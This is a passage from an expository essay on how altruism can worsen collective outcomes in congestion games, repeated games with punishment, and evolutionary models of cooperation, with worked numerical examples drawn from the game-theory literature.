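Unequal access to the tunnel causes the problem. If everyone could use it, the altruists would choose it over the bridge and the mountain road, and the average travel time would stay at 1 hour with half the drivers altruistic. If all drivers were altruistic, a quarter of the traffic would use the bridge and the average would fall to 0.875 hours. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, show that on any parallel network, where the routes share no roads, altruists never raise total delay if every route is open to everyone.

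Open access is not enough on more complicated networks. Brown and Marden take Braess's layout and add a highway directly from Start to End. There are 2 units of traffic. A narrow road takes as many hours as it has units of traffic, a wide road takes 1 hour, the shortcut takes no time, and the highway always takes 3 hours. Selfish drivers split evenly between the two old routes and travel for 2 hours each, for a total of 4, which is the best possible total.

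If half the drivers become altruistic, there is an equilibrium in which all the selfish drivers use the shortcut and all the altruists use the highway. An altruist has no reason to switch to an old route, because it would take 2 hours and add 1 hour to other people's journeys, which is no better than 3 hours on the highway. The selfish drivers still need 2 hours, but the altruists need 3, so the total rises to 5. As with the bridge, a small change removes the tie. If the highway took 2.9 hours, the only equilibrium would have a total of 4.9. Brown and Marden present the example in terms of tolls, since a driver who responds fully to a toll equal to the delay they impose chooses the same routes as an altruist.

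Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, give conditions under which this cannot happen. All traffic has the same origin and destination, each driver is a negligible part of it, and each is either fully selfish or fully altruistic. In addition:

- the network is series-parallel;
- altruistic and selfish drivers have access to the same routes;
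- every feasible route through the network is open, a property they call "Braess-resistant";
- the delay on each road is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, so it never falls as traffic grows.

When all of these conditions hold, turning selfish drivers into altruists never increases total delay, no matter how many drivers are already altruistic, though it may leave the total unchanged.

The condition about feasible routes matters because rules about which roads drivers may combine can recreate Braess's shortcut even in a series-parallel network. For example, a journey might have two stages, with a choice between a narrow and a wide road at each stage, and a separate highway that bypasses both stages. This network is series-parallel. If a rule forbids drivers from taking the wide road at both stages, the remaining choices are the same as those in Brown and Marden's example, and altruists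 can again raise the total from 4 to 5. Without the rule, altruists could use both wide roads, which would take 2 hours and delay nobody, and the total would stay at 4.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Braess's original network is not series-parallel, yet altruists helped there whatever share of the traffic they made up. Few cities meet the conditions, because an ordinary street grid isn't series-parallel and its drivers don't all have the same origin and destination. So for most real networks, we can't use this theorem to determine whether altruists would improve traffic or make it worse.

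### Half the drivers altruistic, or every driver half altruistic

In every harmful example so far, some drivers were fully altruistic and others were not altruistic at all. If all drivers are equally altruistic and each is a negligible part of the traffic, raising their shared level of altruism never increases total travel time on any network with convex delays.

The reason follows from a result in Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*. Selfish drivers, without intending to, settle into the traffic pattern that minimises a quantity *P*. Each road contributes to *P* the area under its curve of delay against traffic, from zero up to its current traffic. If everyone has altruism level *α*, the drivers instead minimise (1 − *α*)*P* + *αC*, where *C* is total travel time. Raising *α* moves weight from *P* to *C*, so *C* cannot go up.

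On the network with the 2.9-hour highway, total travel time stays at 4 if every driver has an altruism level of 0.5, but rises to 4.9 if half the drivers are fully altruistic. Average altruism is the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues show that when delays are linear and every driver has an altruism level of 0.5, total travel time is at most about 7% above the optimum on any network. In Brown's example, where half the drivers are altruistic, it is 50% above the optimum.

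A small amount of uniform altruism may still achieve nothing. In the city with 4,000 drivers, everyone keeps using the shortcut until the altruism level passes 0.125, because below that level even a full narrow road seems better to them than a wide one. At 0.5, half of them use it and the average journey takes 67.5 minutes, the same as when half the drivers are full altruists. Braess's original network therefore doesn't show the difference between the two kinds of population.

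Chen and colleagues cite a proof that, on general networks where drivers differ in altruism, the price of anarchy has no upper limit if delays can be arbitrarily steep. This holds even when nearly all drivers are altruistic and every route is open to everyone. With such steep delays, the price of anarchy also has no upper limit when all drivers are selfish, even with only two roads. But if each driver only chooses among parallel roads, the price of anarchy is at most 1 divided by the average altruism level, however steep the delays. If half the drivers are altruistic, it is at most 2.

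### When there are only a few players

A single car among thousands hardly affects anyone else's journey. In a game with a few players, such as firms sharing equipment, one player's move can change the costs of all the others. Even uniform altruism can then do harm. Chen and colleagues compare several classes of game in which every player has the same altruism level. These are their price-of-anarchy figures:

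| Game | Everyone selfish | Everyone fully altruistic |
|---|---|---|
| Few players, linear congestion | 2.5 | 3 |
| *n* players splitting the cost of what they use | *n* | no limit |
| Few players, utility games | 2 | 2 |
| Few players, each choosing one road with linear delay | 4/3 | 1 |
| Very many drivers, linear delay | 4/3 | 1 |

In linear congestion games, players choose combinations of roads or machines that slow down as more players use them. Utility games include those in which players choose where to put facilities and may duplicate each other's work. In utility games, altruism does not change the ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare at the worst equilibrium.

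Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, illustrate cost-splitting with a choice between two facilities. In a version with different numbers, ten firms share an old data line that costs 19 a month, so each pays 1.9. A new line would cost 1 a month, split equally among its users. A selfish firm switches at once, because it would pay at most 1 on the new line. The others follow, and the ten firms then pay a total of 1 a month.

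If every firm now has an altruism level of 0.5, a firm that leaves alone still saves 0.9, but the other nine must cover its old share of 1.9. The firm gives their extra cost half weight, or 0.95, which is more than it saves, so it stays. All ten can therefore remain on the old line and pay 19, although each cares about the others and knows the prices. In the High-Low game, selfish players could get stuck just as easily as altruists, but here only altruists can. They don't have to get stuck, though, because if all ten somehow reached the new line, they would stay there too.

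Chen and colleagues' general explanation is that altruists consider the harm a move would do to others, so more outcomes are stable. The worst stable outcome can therefore be worse, but the best can also be better. In linear congestion games, they show that the total delay in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + *α*) times the optimum. This bound falls from 2 for selfish players (*α* = 0) to 1 for full altruists (*α* = 1), which fits the earlier result that the best outcome is always an equilibrium when everyone shares the same goal. The effect of altruism in these games therefore depends on whether the players can reach the good equilibrium.

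In *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making*, Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2024) study fully altruistic players who can form groups and change their choices jointly. In the classes of congestion game they examine, the worst-case guarantee improves as the permitted group size grows. Changing players' goals helps less if they still act alone. In linear congestion games, even the best-designed individual goals only lower the worst case to about 2.01, from 2.5 with selfish goals and 3 with altruistic ones.

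Sometimes only a very large group can improve the outcome by acting together. If the ten firms were fully altruistic, all ten would have to leave together to lower the total bill. If only nine left, the bill would rise from 19 to 20, because the tenth would still have to pay for the old line.

The results for choosing a single road need a similar qualification, because they assume that each player makes a definite choice. Suppose ten drivers each pick one of ten identical roads at random, and the delay on a road equals the number of cars on it. The expected total delay is 19, against 10 if they spread out. No driver, selfish or altruistic, can do better by changing only their own choice, so altruism neither causes the problem nor solves it.

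### Worst cases and ordinary networks

Brown's figure of 1.5 is the maximum across all series-parallel networks with linear delays. It doesn't measure how common such bad networks are, or what would happen on an average one. In his example, the loss depends on the length of the mountain road. If the road takes *d* hours, with *d* between 1 and 2, the altruists use it and the average journey takes (1 + *d*)/2 hours. The loss is 10% when *d* is 1.2 and approaches 50% only when *d* is close to 2, the longest detour the altruists will accept. Above 2 hours they stay on the bridge and there is no loss.

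Yi and Wei study particular networks instead of worst cases. They assume that each road's delay is a fixed time plus a congestion term that grows with a power of traffic, and that this power is the same on every road. If all routes take equally long when empty, altruists have no effect on total delay, because they rank the routes as selfish drivers do. If altruists replace some of the selfish drivers on each route without pushing any onto other routes, the total can't rise. Yi and Wei also give a test for harm when delays are linear and altruists are few. It compares the extra time altruists accept on their new route with the change their move causes in everyone's travel time.

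They then calculated total delay for a Braess network with an additional direct road. With their original settings, total delay fell overall as the share of altruistic cars grew from 0 to 100%. With a different delay on the direct road, the total rose until about 5% of cars were altruistic, then fell. A city that introduced altruistic cars gradually could therefore see traffic get slightly worse at first, and might wrongly conclude that adding more would make it worse still.

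Evidence from actual roads is thin. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Youn and Jeong, 2007) estimated the price of anarchy from travel times in the road networks of several major cities. Such estimates show how much time better routing could save, but not whether a mixture of altruists and selfish drivers would save it. In 2014 Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism makes equilibria better or worse. A low price of anarchy doesn't rule out harm from altruism. In both the tunnel and the highway examples, selfish drivers had already found the best possible arrangement, so altruists could only make it worse.

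## Repeated-interaction models: how altruism can weaken punishment

Unlike drivers in the traffic models, people who interact repeatedly can retaliate against one another. The prospect of retaliation often makes even selfish people cooperate, so altruism has less to add. Altruism may also weaken the threat of retaliation that sustains this cooperation.

### How a threat sustains cooperation

Suppose Bill and Rose, from the cap game, play with fresh caps every week, and after each week there is a fixed chance δ that they will play again. Both are selfish. They agree to give every week until someone keeps a cap, and from then on to keep forever. If Rose breaks the agreement, she gains 1 this week (3 instead of 2) and loses 1 in every later week (1 instead of 2). She can expect δ/(1 − δ) later weeks, which is one week when δ is 50%, so she does better by giving if δ is above 50%.

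The threat is credible because neither player has to act against their own interest to carry it out. Once the agreement has broken down, each expects the other to keep, and keeping is the best reply. The folk theorem is a general result of this kind. If players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit them to.

Altruism makes this particular agreement easier to sustain. Suppose Bill and Rose each give the other's payoff a weight of 0.25. Rose now gains only 0.5 from keeping instead of giving, because she counts a quarter of Bill's loss of 2. In each later week without gifts she loses 1.25, which is her own loss of 1 plus a quarter of Bill's. The agreement now holds if the chance of another week is at least 29%. Both would still carry out the threat, because they would give unprompted only if the weight were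 above 0.5.

### When altruists cannot make the threat

In *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, Bernheim and Stark (1988) examined cases where altruists would not carry out threats to punish. They argued that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they "may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayals". Others may then see an altruist as a "softy" and ignore the threats.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can lower welfare. Two neighbours each decide every week how much to help the other:

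| Help given | Cost to the helper | Worth to the neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A little | 2 | 9 |
| A lot | 8 | 16 |

If both help a lot, each ends the week with 8. Selfish neighbours can sustain this by threatening to stop helping altogether. A neighbour who cheats saves 8 this week and loses 8 in every later week, so the agreement holds if the chance of another week is at least 50%. In this example, the chance is 60%.

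If each neighbour instead has an altruism level of 0.3, each will give a little help whatever happens, because it costs 2 and the neighbour's benefit of 9 counts as 2.7. Neither can therefore believe the other's threat to stop helping altogether. If the agreement fails, both still give a little help and get 7 a week instead of 8, which is a weak punishment. A cheat who drops from a lot of help to a little saves 6 and counts the neighbour's loss of 7 as 2.1, for a net gain of 3.9. In each later week the cheat loses 1.3, which is 1 personally plus 0.3 for the neighbour's loss. These losses cancel the gain only if they are expected to last three weeks, which requires a 75% chance of continuing each week. At 60%, the agreement collapses and the altruists get 7 each, whereas the selfish neighbours got 8.

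The altruists also have a higher minimum payoff. If the chance of another week were only 20%, the same kind of threat could not sustain even a little help between selfish neighbours, so they would get nothing, while the altruists would still get 7 each.

The effect of altruism also changes with its level. At 0.2, the neighbours would not help unprompted, so the threat to stop helping is still believable, and a one-in-three chance of continuing is enough to sustain a lot of help. At 0.3, that chance has to be at least 75%. Above about 0.86, they help a lot without any threat. Stark, writing alone in 1989, compared the growth of altruism in a group to bread dough, which has to rise gradually, so a group trying to become more altruistic may have to get worse before it gets better.

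Bernheim and Stark obtained their result by assuming that after a betrayal people go back to what they would do in a single meeting. Povey (2012), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, points out that they chose this assumption for its simplicity and knew that harsher punishments are often available. In the neighbours' case, a harsher punishment lets the altruists sustain their agreement. Suppose that after any betrayal both stop helping for one week and then resume, and that if either helps during that week, the week starts again. A cheat still gains 3.9 but now loses 10.4 the next week, so the agreement holds whenever the chance of continuing is at least 37.5%. That is lower than the 50% needed by the selfish neighbours, who have no harsher punishment available.

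So whether altruism does harm here depends on whether two people who are fond of each other can go a week without giving each other easy but valuable help. Both would prefer to skip that week. If each expects the other to agree to skip it, the threat of punishment is again not credible.

Bernheim and Stark also argue that altruism can make a person exploitable. Povey describes their three-stage game between A, who is partly altruistic, and B, who is selfish. A decides how much of her money to spend now, then B decides how much of his to spend, and finally A decides how much more to spend and leaves the rest to B. B overspends because A will make up some of the shortfall, as in the Samaritan's dilemma. A anticipates this and overspends at the start, which leaves less for B to count on. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* describes such moves as undesirable actions that an altruist takes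 to discourage later exploitation. Both people's spending is badly timed as a result, and the outcome can be less efficient when A is more altruistic.

Altruism does not always make cooperation harder, and Bernheim and Stark did not claim that it does. They thought high levels of altruism were generally beneficial, and they proved that the outcome of their repeated game approaches the best one as altruism approaches equal concern for everyone. In *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, Nakao (2008) found that altruism in the repeated prisoner's dilemma reduces the temptation to defect but also makes future punishment less effective, and that the net effect depends on the shape of the players' cost functions. In the example of the neighbours, the damage comes from the option to give a little help, which costs 2 and is worth 9. If they could only help a lot or not at all, altruism would make the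 agreement easier to sustain at every level of altruism.

A field study of farming households in West Africa fits the argument. According to Marginal Revolution's *Altruism toward others can hinder cooperation* (2016), Akresh, Chen and Moore found that co-wives farmed more efficiently with each other than husbands and wives did, and they explain this with a model in which co-wives are less altruistic towards one another.

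### Goodwill that cancels resentment

Bernheim and Stark's altruists punish only by withdrawing cooperation. In many groups, people also punish in ways that leave themselves worse off, such as quarrelling with a shirker, shunning him or refusing him favours. *Is altruism bad for cooperation?* (Hwang and Bowles, 2012) models this kind of punishment in a group whose members contribute once to a shared project and can then punish one another.

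Each of *n* members chooses a contribution *e* between 0 and 1. Every unit contributed returns φ to each member, and contributing *e* costs the contributor *e*²/2. Member *i*'s payoff from the project, πᵢ, is therefore φ times everyone's total contributions, minus *eᵢ*²/2. Each member then acts to maximise

*uᵢ* = πᵢ − *sᵢ* − *cᵢ* + [1/(*n* − 1)] Σ (*a* + λ*bⱼ*)(πⱼ − *sᵢⱼ*),

where the sum runs over all the other members *j*. Here *sᵢ* is the punishment that *i* receives, *cᵢ* is what *i* spends on punishing, and *sᵢⱼ* is the punishment that *i* inflicts on *j*. The important part is the bracket (*a* + λ*bⱼ*), which is the weight *i* puts on *j*'s payoff. Altruism, *a*, is the part that doesn't depend on what *j* has done. Reciprocity, λ, multiplies *j*'s standing, *bⱼ* = 2*eⱼ* − 1, which runs from −1 for contributing nothing to 1 for contributing everything.

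A member who has contributed little has negative standing. If λ is large enough, the whole weight becomes negative, and the others are willing to pay to reduce that member's payoff. Altruism pushes the weight back up. The two cancel when *a* + λ(2*e* − 1) = 0, which gives the no-punishment threshold:

*e* = (λ − *a*)/(2λ).

Nobody punishes a member who contributes at least this much, and the threshold falls as altruism rises.

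In a group of ten with λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.3, each unit contributed brings the group 3 in total. The group therefore does best when everyone contributes fully, which gives each member 2.5. Purely selfish members who never punish would contribute 0.3 each and get 0.86.

With reciprocity but no altruism, the threshold is 0.5. A member who cuts her contribution from 0.5 to 0.3 gains 0.02 from the project but suffers punishment of 0.16, so she doesn't. She also doesn't give more than 0.5, because the extra cost would exceed her own return. Everyone contributes 0.5 and gets 1.38, and nobody spends anything on punishment because nobody falls short.

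If altruism rises to 0.08, the threshold drops to 0.4, and everyone's contribution drops with it. The table continues the calculation.

| Altruism (*a*) | Contribution | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.11 |
| 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.38 |
| Just under 1 | 0.63 | 1.70 |

When altruism is 0.16, the members contribute no more than purely selfish people would. They have enough goodwill to forgive a contribution of 0.3, but it only cancels their resentment, so on balance they don't care about one another's payoffs. At higher levels of altruism, some goodwill is left over and contributions rise again, but they return to 0.5 only when altruism reaches about 0.67.

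Hwang and Bowles divide levels of altruism into three ranges. In the lowest range, members contribute less than the threshold and accept some punishment, and more altruism raises contributions. In the middle range, they contribute just enough to avoid punishment, and more altruism lowers contributions. In the top range, they contribute more than the threshold out of goodwill, and more altruism raises contributions again. In the example, the middle range runs from −0.4, well into spite, to 0.16, so the bottom range does not appear in the table. With much weaker reciprocity (λ = 0.05), all three ranges appear at positive levels of altruism. Contributions rise slightly to 0.4 as altruism reaches 0.01, fall to 0.3 at 0.02, and rise from there.

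The harmful range therefore widens with reciprocity and disappears when λ is 0. A moderate increase in kindness can do the most harm in groups that rely heavily on members' readiness to punish. Hwang and Bowles also considered populations in which some members are altruistic reciprocators and the rest are selfish. The same pattern appears if reciprocators make up more than a quarter of a large population and some further conditions hold. The harmful range widens as their share grows.

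One reason for caution about the model is that, taken literally, it implies that spite helps groups. At *a* = −0.4 the threshold is 1, everyone contributes fully to avoid punishment, and each member gets 2.5. Real groups of spiteful people seldom do so well, partly because people who are punished take revenge. Hwang and Bowles acknowledge that they left out such revenge, and that the losses from punishment can exceed the gains from the cooperation it produces.

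The other concerns the scale of altruism. The factor 1/(*n* − 1) divides a member's altruism among everyone else. A member with *a* = 0.16 in a group of ten gives each of the other nine a weight of less than 0.02, and even a value just under 1 comes to about 0.11 per person. By the standard of the cap game, all the altruism in the table is weak. A member who counted all ten people equally would contribute fully, since an extra unit never costs the contributor more than 1 and brings the group 3. The model gives a reason to worry about weak altruism in a group that depends on resentment, but it doesn't cover impartial concern.

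### Povey's island

In the models above, altruists might do better with better-chosen punishments, as the neighbours did with their week of refusals. To get a more general result, Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, worked out the harshest punishment that a group with a given level of altruism can credibly threaten, and asked whether it is enough.

He illustrates the model with an island whose inhabitants sit in adjoining gardens, drinking beer. They finish one at a time, and each must either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A thrown bottle lowers the garden owner's payoff by 1, while walking lowers the walker's payoff by between 0 and 1, depending on how far away the bin is that time. Throwing therefore never gives a higher total payoff than walking, so the best collective outcome is no litter.

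If only one islander ever moves, more altruism can only reduce littering, because someone with altruism level θ throws the bottle when the effort of the walk exceeds θ. When a long line of islanders has yet to move, the later ones can threaten to throw their bottles into the garden of anyone who litters. Altruism then has three effects.

- The temptation effect is that altruists gain less from littering. When the walk costs 1, a selfish islander saves 1 by throwing, and an altruist counts the saving as 1 − θ.
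- The willingness effect is that altruists are less ready to punish. Left to themselves, they throw a bottle at a culprit only when the walk costs more than θ.
- The severity effect is that punishment hurts altruists less. Each bottle in a culprit's garden has spared somebody a walk, and an altruistic culprit takes some comfort in that. Povey compares it to a fine that the authorities spend on other people. They could burn the money to make the fine hurt more, but that would be a waste.

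The islanders can partly overcome their reluctance to punish if anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target. How well this works depends on their patience, which Povey measures with a discount factor δ. A loss one turn from now counts δ times as much as the same loss today, so δ has the same role as the chance of another week in the neighbours' case. If θ is no higher than δ, the islanders can be relied on to throw every bottle at a culprit, even when the bin is close by. Once θ exceeds δ, they start to spare the culprit.

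The following figures come from Povey's formulas, with δ = 0.8 and all walk lengths equally likely. The second column gives the gain, as the islander values it, from littering when the walk is longest. The fourth column gives the expected loss from the punishment that follows.

| Altruism level | Gain from littering | Later bottles thrown at the culprit | Loss from punishment | Litter-free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
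| 0 | 1 | all | 4 | yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | all | 3 | yes |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | all | 2.4 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 17% | 0.12 | yes |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 6% | 0.02 | no |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.0006 | no |

Full altruists would not litter, because even the longest walk is no worse than the harm it prevents. They also could not be punished, since moving a bottle from one garden to another leaves the total harm unchanged. Islanders just short of full altruism are still slightly tempted to litter, but they can be punished only very weakly. Halving the distance to full altruism halves the temptation. It also roughly halves both the number of bottles the islanders will throw at a culprit and the amount each one hurts, so the punishment falls to about a quarter. The punishment must therefore become too weak at some point before altruism is complete. Povey proves that this happens however patient the islanders are,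 for a wide class of distributions of the length of the walk, and even if they use punishments that start harshly and then ease off.

He then asks which level of altruism keeps the island clean over the widest range of patience. When all lengths of walk are equally likely, the best level is about 0.42, which keeps the island clean for any δ above 0.42. Selfish islanders need a δ of at least 0.5. With other distributions the best level varies, but it is never below 0.38 and never as high as 1. So a fair amount of altruism is better than none, even by a measure that counts only perfect outcomes.

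The loss from excessive altruism may also be small. It almost vanishes near full altruism, because the islanders litter only when the walk bothers them nearly as much as the bottle would bother their neighbour. The largest losses occur at lower levels of altruism. When δ is 0.5, just enough for selfish islanders to keep the island clean, islanders with an altruism level of 0.75 throw one bottle in eight. But those are the bottles with the longest walks, and the average loss per turn is about 0.008, compared with 0.5 if everyone littered every time. When δ is 0.4, selfish islanders throw a third of their bottles, more than the altruists, who throw about 18%. Povey stresses that the losses can be more than negligible, and they may well be larger with other distributions, but in this example very altruistic islanders come close to the best outcome whether or not they are patient.

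He draws a bolder conclusion, that heavy reliance on outside incentives may be the best arrangement for complex societies and not merely a remedy for people's selfishness. He also warns against trying to improve society by making people "nicer". The model offers some support for this, but it shows only that such attempts could do harm. It also makes important simplifications, assuming that all the islanders are equally altruistic, that everybody sees every throw, and that nobody minds whom they hit. A group with a few stern members and many kind ones might do better than the model predicts.

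Povey also assumes that the islanders never agree to drop a punishment once it has begun. In the earlier thesis he admits that a planner who could reset everyone's expectations after an offence would be tempted to "let bygones be bygones", because punishing only adds to the litter. A group that gives in to this temptation loses its best threats. Selfish groups are tempted too, since their members also suffer while a punishment lasts. Adding renegotiation to the model therefore need not hurt altruistic groups more than selfish ones.

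The same reasoning applies to groups whose cooperation harms outsiders. Povey suggests that firms may find it easier to collude if each cares partly about its own profit than if all care only about their joint profit. If concern for one another made it harder for a cartel to keep its members to their agreement, customers would gain at the members' expense.

### Why people punish

Hwang and Bowles's result depends on reciprocators punishing because they want the shirker to suffer, not to change anybody's behaviour. Goodwill towards the shirker therefore reduces their motive to punish.

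They cite two experiments in support. Falk and colleagues (2005) had people play a public goods game only once, so punishment could not improve later behaviour. Punishing also cost the punisher as much as it cost the target, so it could not narrow the gap between them. Even so, 60% of cooperators punished defectors. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010) ran a game of several rounds but did not tell targets about their punishment until the end, and people still punished low contributors. This is good evidence that many people punish for its own sake. But both experiments deliberately prevented punishment from changing behaviour, so they do not rule out other motives when it can.

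An altruist who thinks ahead might punish more than a selfish person would. In the group of ten, a member who cuts her contribution from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the other nine members' combined payoff by 0.54. If a punishment of 0.16 would stop her from doing it again, someone who cared about all ten could consider it worthwhile. Hwang and Bowles concede that if punishers are "strategic" in this way, more altruism might increase both punishment and contributions, though they think that assumption is unrealistic.

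Hwang and Bowles also concede that a person who cares about a shirker's victims may become angrier with him for that reason, which could offset the reluctance to hurt him. In their formula, an increase in altruism, *a*, softens feelings towards everyone equally, including shirkers, and never makes anyone more indignant. This seems to be the formula's least realistic feature, since people are often fiercest when defending those they love. But the formula also omits the distress that altruists may feel when they punish, and including it would strengthen the result. Laboratory data on whether altruists punish less, some of which Hwang and Bowles cite, are better evidence of the net effect than intuitions about either feeling.

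The effect also depends on the group using punishment. If members reward high contributors instead, more altruism cannot lower contributions, because altruists are willing to reward people who deserve it. Milder sanctions may also avoid some of the problem, since an altruist who would not fine a friend might still be willing to criticize one. Hwang and Bowles note that gossip, ridicule or a plain statement that someone has broken a norm can raise contributions through shame, at little or no material cost.

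Finally, the harm requires the same people to be both altruistic and inclined to punish. If some members are altruists who never punish and others are reciprocators with no general goodwill, then making the altruists kinder does not weaken the threat of punishment. Hwang and Bowles did not study this case in detail, but they suggest that more altruism would then have only good effects.

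## Evolutionary models: how unconditional cooperators let defectors in

The agents in the previous models chose their actions based on what they expected others to do. In an evolutionary model, each agent follows one fixed strategy, and the number of agents following each strategy changes over time. Now and then an agent copies another, usually one with a higher payoff, so strategies with higher payoffs spread. The same mathematics can describe genes, customs that people imitate, or populations of language-model agents in which developers copy the best performers. Occasionally an agent also switches to a random strategy, which biologists call mutation. Mutation keeps bringing back strategies that have died out.

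Altruism weakened punishment in a fixed group because kind people were reluctant to punish. In evolutionary models, punishment can weaken because the agents who would retaliate become rare, even though no agent becomes more reluctant to punish.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose an agent who helps loses 1 point and the other agent gains 3, and two agents who meet play ten rounds on average. Agents can be defectors, who never help; unconditional cooperators, who always help; or reciprocators, who play tit-for-tat, Bill's strategy of helping first and then copying the other's last move. The table gives the expected total for the agent named on the left.

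| | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 30 | 0 |

In a population of defectors, everyone earns 0. A single tit-for-tat player loses 1 to each of them and will probably die out. But tit-for-tat players earn 20 with each other, so they do better than defectors once they make up more than 1/18 (about 6%) of the population. In a small population, they can reach that share by chance, and they then replace the defectors.

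Everyone now earns 20. If an unconditional cooperator appears, it also earns 20, because nobody defects, so tit-for-tat players never retaliate and the two strategies behave identically. Neither has an advantage, so their shares change at random, a process called neutral drift. In a population of 100, the descendants and imitators of one unconditional cooperator have a 1 in 63 chance of growing to 63 before they die out.

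That number determines whether defectors can spread. If a fraction *x* of the population cooperates unconditionally and the rest play tit-for-tat, a defector earns 30*x* + 3(1 − *x*), or 3 + 27*x*. Everyone else earns 20, so defectors spread if *x* is above 17/27, about 63%, and die out if it is below. If defectors take over completely, everyone goes back to earning 0.

For a benefit *b*, a cost *c* and *n* expected rounds, the threshold is [(*b* − *c*)*n* − *b*] / [*b*(*n* − 1)]. With the same benefit and cost, it is 33% for two rounds and 56% for four. Longer relationships make the group safer, but with these values the threshold always stays below two thirds.

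Until someone defects, the drift does not affect the group's welfare, so a population with 90% unconditional cooperators is exactly as well off as one with 10%. An observer who measured only welfare, or only how often agents cooperate, would not notice the drift.

### Getting in is not the same as taking over

Defectors can start to spread when unconditional cooperators make up more than 63% of the population, but the invasion can still fail. Defectors gain mainly from unconditional cooperators, who lose 10 in each meeting with a defector, while tit-for-tat players lose only 1. The unconditional cooperators therefore decline fastest, and the defectors run out of agents to exploit.

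In the standard equations for a very large population, a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. With the payoffs above, tit-for-tat players earn more than the average whenever defectors are present and tit-for-tat has more than 1/18 of the population. If a few defectors arrive when 80% of agents cooperate unconditionally and 20% play tit-for-tat, the defectors grow to about 30% of the population and then die out, leaving about 31% unconditional cooperators and 69% tit-for-tat players. Defectors take over permanently only if unconditional cooperators start above 17/18 of the population, or about 94%.

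In a small population, chance can eliminate the last reciprocators well before that point. But a small, steady supply of defectors can protect a group by keeping unconditional cooperators from becoming too common. The danger is greatest during long periods without defection, when reciprocators and unconditional cooperators behave identically.

### Early simulations and indirect invasion

Tit-for-tat became famous when it won two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. In 1992, the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which strategies competed and spread. Tit-for-tat ended the dominance of defectors, but more forgiving strategies later replaced it. García and van Veelen (2018) note in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that tit-for-tat needed a varied population to get started and had much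 poorer chances in a uniform one.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found a cycle in finite populations from defectors to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperators and back to defectors. They also found that the population can spend almost all of its time playing tit-for-tat, so we cannot infer from the cycle alone how much cooperation a population loses.

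That depends partly on which strategies the modeller includes. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, object that two of the three strategies in the 2005 model are cooperative, which gives cooperation an unfair advantage when payoffs only weakly influence copying. The model also subtracts a little from tit-for-tat's payoff for its complexity, so unconditional cooperators have an advantage over it and don't have to rely on drift to spread. García and Traulsen ran their own version with every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move, and cooperation fell modestly. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* adds a fourth strategy, which does the opposite of what its opponent last did. With 100 players who make mistakes 1% of the time, the same cycle appears, along with a longer one that passes through the new strategy,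 and defectors are the most common type.

Defectors cannot invade a tit-for-tat population directly. Another strategy must drift in first, one that does exactly as well as tit-for-tat in that population but does badly against defectors. García and van Veelen call this an indirect invasion. They had earlier proved that every equilibrium is vulnerable to indirect invasion when the repeated game is long enough and agents can use any strategy.

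This includes the equilibrium in which everyone defects. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies, behaves like a defector among defectors, so it can drift in too. Suppose it has become common and a new strategy appears that helps in the first two rounds and copies after that. The newcomer loses 1 in the first round, but its suspicious partner copies the help in the second, and the two cooperate from then on. Cooperation can therefore also invade defection after a neutral strategy drifts in. Unconditional cooperators are only one of many strategies that make such invasions possible, so removing them would not end the cycling.

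García and van Veelen checked this by simulating populations of 512 and 1,024 agents, with no limit on how complicated strategies could be. Average payoffs rose and fell repeatedly as cooperation spread and collapsed. Since the theory holds however complicated the strategies are, they argue that smarter agents would not escape the cycle, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how agents come up with new strategies.

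### Mistakes, and a reciprocator that exploits the kind

All of this assumes that agents rarely or never make mistakes. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, studied very long games in which players occasionally make the wrong move. When the only strategies were tit-for-tat and defection, a large population settled on tit-for-tat as long as the benefit of helping exceeded its cost. Adding unconditional cooperation as a third strategy made the population settle on defection instead.

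This is close to a controlled test of whether more cooperative agents can make collective outcomes worse, because the game stays the same and only a more cooperative strategy is added. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, tit-for-tat players average 1 per round and defectors average 0, so the population loses nearly all of its payoff when the strategy is added.

Tit-for-tat players average 1 instead of 2 because they retaliate against accidental defections. After one player defects by mistake, the two take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. An unconditional cooperator doesn't retaliate, so it soon returns to mutual help and earns nearly 2. Unconditional cooperators therefore spread through a tit-for-tat population faster than they would by drift alone, and defectors then replace them.

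Mistakes can also restore cooperation. In 1993, Nowak and Sigmund proposed another reciprocating strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift. A player using it repeats their last move if the other player helped and switches otherwise. When one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both return to helping, so their average payoff is nearly 2.

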